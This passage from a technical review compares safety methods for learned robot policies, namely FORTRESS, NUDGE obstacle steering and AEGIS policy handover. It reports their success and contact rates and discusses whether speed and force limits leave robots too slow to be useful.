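On data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot walking through a room under construction, the danger check's balanced accuracy ranged from 66% to 90% across three text models. Asking a slower reasoning model about each scene directly gave 64 to 87%. Ganai and colleagues note that FORTRESS treats dangerous areas as fixed, so it isn't designed for a person who walks into the retreat path.

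### Steering around obstacles without an alarm

NUDGE (Guo and Kavraki, 2026, *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*) changes the policy's action chunk while the policy is generating it, and needs neither an alarm nor a separate fallback.

Many policies start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk of actions over several steps. During this process, NUDGE calculates where the partly refined chunk would move the arm. It models the arm as a set of spheres and measures their distance from obstacles in a 3D map. If any sphere would come too close, NUDGE adjusts the chunk to move the arm away from the obstacle, and the policy continues refining it. The final motion therefore tends to avoid the obstacle and still resemble the motions the policy learned. NUDGE doesn't work with policies such as OpenVLA that generate actions one number at a time.

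NUDGE is fast mainly because of its map. It takes 3.3 ms to process a new view of the scene, while OmniGuide, a rival method, takes 907 ms. During that processing time, a gripper moving at 0.25 m/s travels less than 1 mm with NUDGE and 23 cm with OmniGuide. On the real robot, steering added 2.5 ms to each policy call.

In the real-world test, a UR5 arm running π0 had to put cubes into a container while someone kept moving a foam obstacle through its path. It completed 62 of 82 trials with NUDGE and 3 of 18 without it. Most of the failures with NUDGE came from grasping or placing, and Guo and Kavraki attribute six to NUDGE's steering.

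They also placed obstacles in simulated tasks and compared NUDGE with RAIL, which checks each finished chunk and replaces an unsafe one with a safe stopping motion. Contact is the share of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle.

| Method | One obstacle: success | One obstacle: contact | Three obstacles: success | Three obstacles: contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 13.2% | 4% | 38.3% |
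| RAIL | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NUDGE | 44% | 2.3% | 13% | 14.0% |

RAIL prevented every contact but almost never finished the task. Its backup motions took up more than three quarters of the time steps and used no information about how to grasp or place the object. NUDGE finished more tasks than the policy alone but still hit obstacles, especially when there were three. It offers no safety guarantee, so it would need a force limit or a verified controller underneath it when used near people.

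Like a detector that reads the policy's activations, NUDGE also can't react to a new obstacle until the next policy call.

### Handing over to a stronger policy

Chen's AEGIS runs a small policy with 450 million parameters and keeps a larger one in memory, so switching between them requires no loading time. The larger policy is a version of π0.5 with 4.1 billion parameters. When a probe on the small policy's activations predicts failure, the large policy takes over at the end of the current chunk.

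Chen tested this on 700 simulated runs. The small policy alone failed in 646 of them. The table compares AEGIS with handovers at other moments that used the large policy for about the same amount of time.

| When the large policy takes over | Failures recovered | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| When the probe predicts failure (AEGIS) | 65 of 646 (10.1%) | 10 of 54 |
| At similar times, but ignoring the probe | 30 of 646 (4.6%) | 17 of 54 |
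| At random | 33 of 646 (5.1%) | 10 of 54 |

The probe roughly doubled the number of recoveries, so its timing carries useful information. But using the large policy from the start would have recovered 31.9% of the failures. Returning to an earlier state and trying again recovered 15.5%, although Chen is inconsistent about which policy made the new attempt. The main advantage of AEGIS is that it saves computing time, because the large policy controls only 38% of the steps.

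The lost successes matter more for a policy good enough to deploy. If a policy failed in 50 of 1,000 runs and these rates stayed the same, AEGIS would prevent about 5 of those failures but cause about 176 of the successful runs to fail. A better policy would probably trigger fewer handovers, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

AEGIS is also designed to finish the task, not to prevent injury. A stronger policy that takes over at the end of a chunk may recover from a bad grasp, but an arm about to hit someone needs to brake before then.

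### Are safe robots too slow to be useful?

Results for the simplest protective measures largely support the objection that speed and force limits make robots too slow or weak to be worth using. A fixed stop zone left the robot with 6.8% of its normal motion, the standard speed limit allowed one lap every six minutes, and RAIL's stops prevented nearly every task.

But the same experiments show that much of this lost efficiency comes from crude limits. A fixed stop zone halts the robot even when it is moving away from the person, whereas SARA shield slows it only when harmful contact is possible. Tonola and colleagues also report efficiency gains of up to 60% when the robot changes its route as people move, instead of slowing down on the original one.

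Many learned policies also move the robot slowly enough that a speed limit would have little effect on them. A gripper moving at 0.25 m/s is well below the 0.49 m/s limit for blunt contact with a hand. Softer and lighter arms can go faster. In the spring model, padding that makes a contact four times softer doubles the speed allowed by the same force limit.

The objection is stronger for heavy loads. If a 20 kg load raises the robot's effective mass from 4 to 24 kg, the speed limit for blunt contact with a hand falls from 0.49 to 0.20 m/s. For a face, it falls to about 0.10 m/s. If a task requires pressing harder than 140 N and a hand could get between the tool and the workpiece, a force limit can't provide the protection, so the task requires distance from people or a physical barrier.

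Tracking people reliably is hardest in homes, and without it the robot must stay slow even in an empty room. That may be acceptable for putting away dishes. But when a robot lifts a person out of bed, contact is unavoidable and a sudden stop could itself cause a fall, so neither slowing down nor stopping is enough to protect the person.
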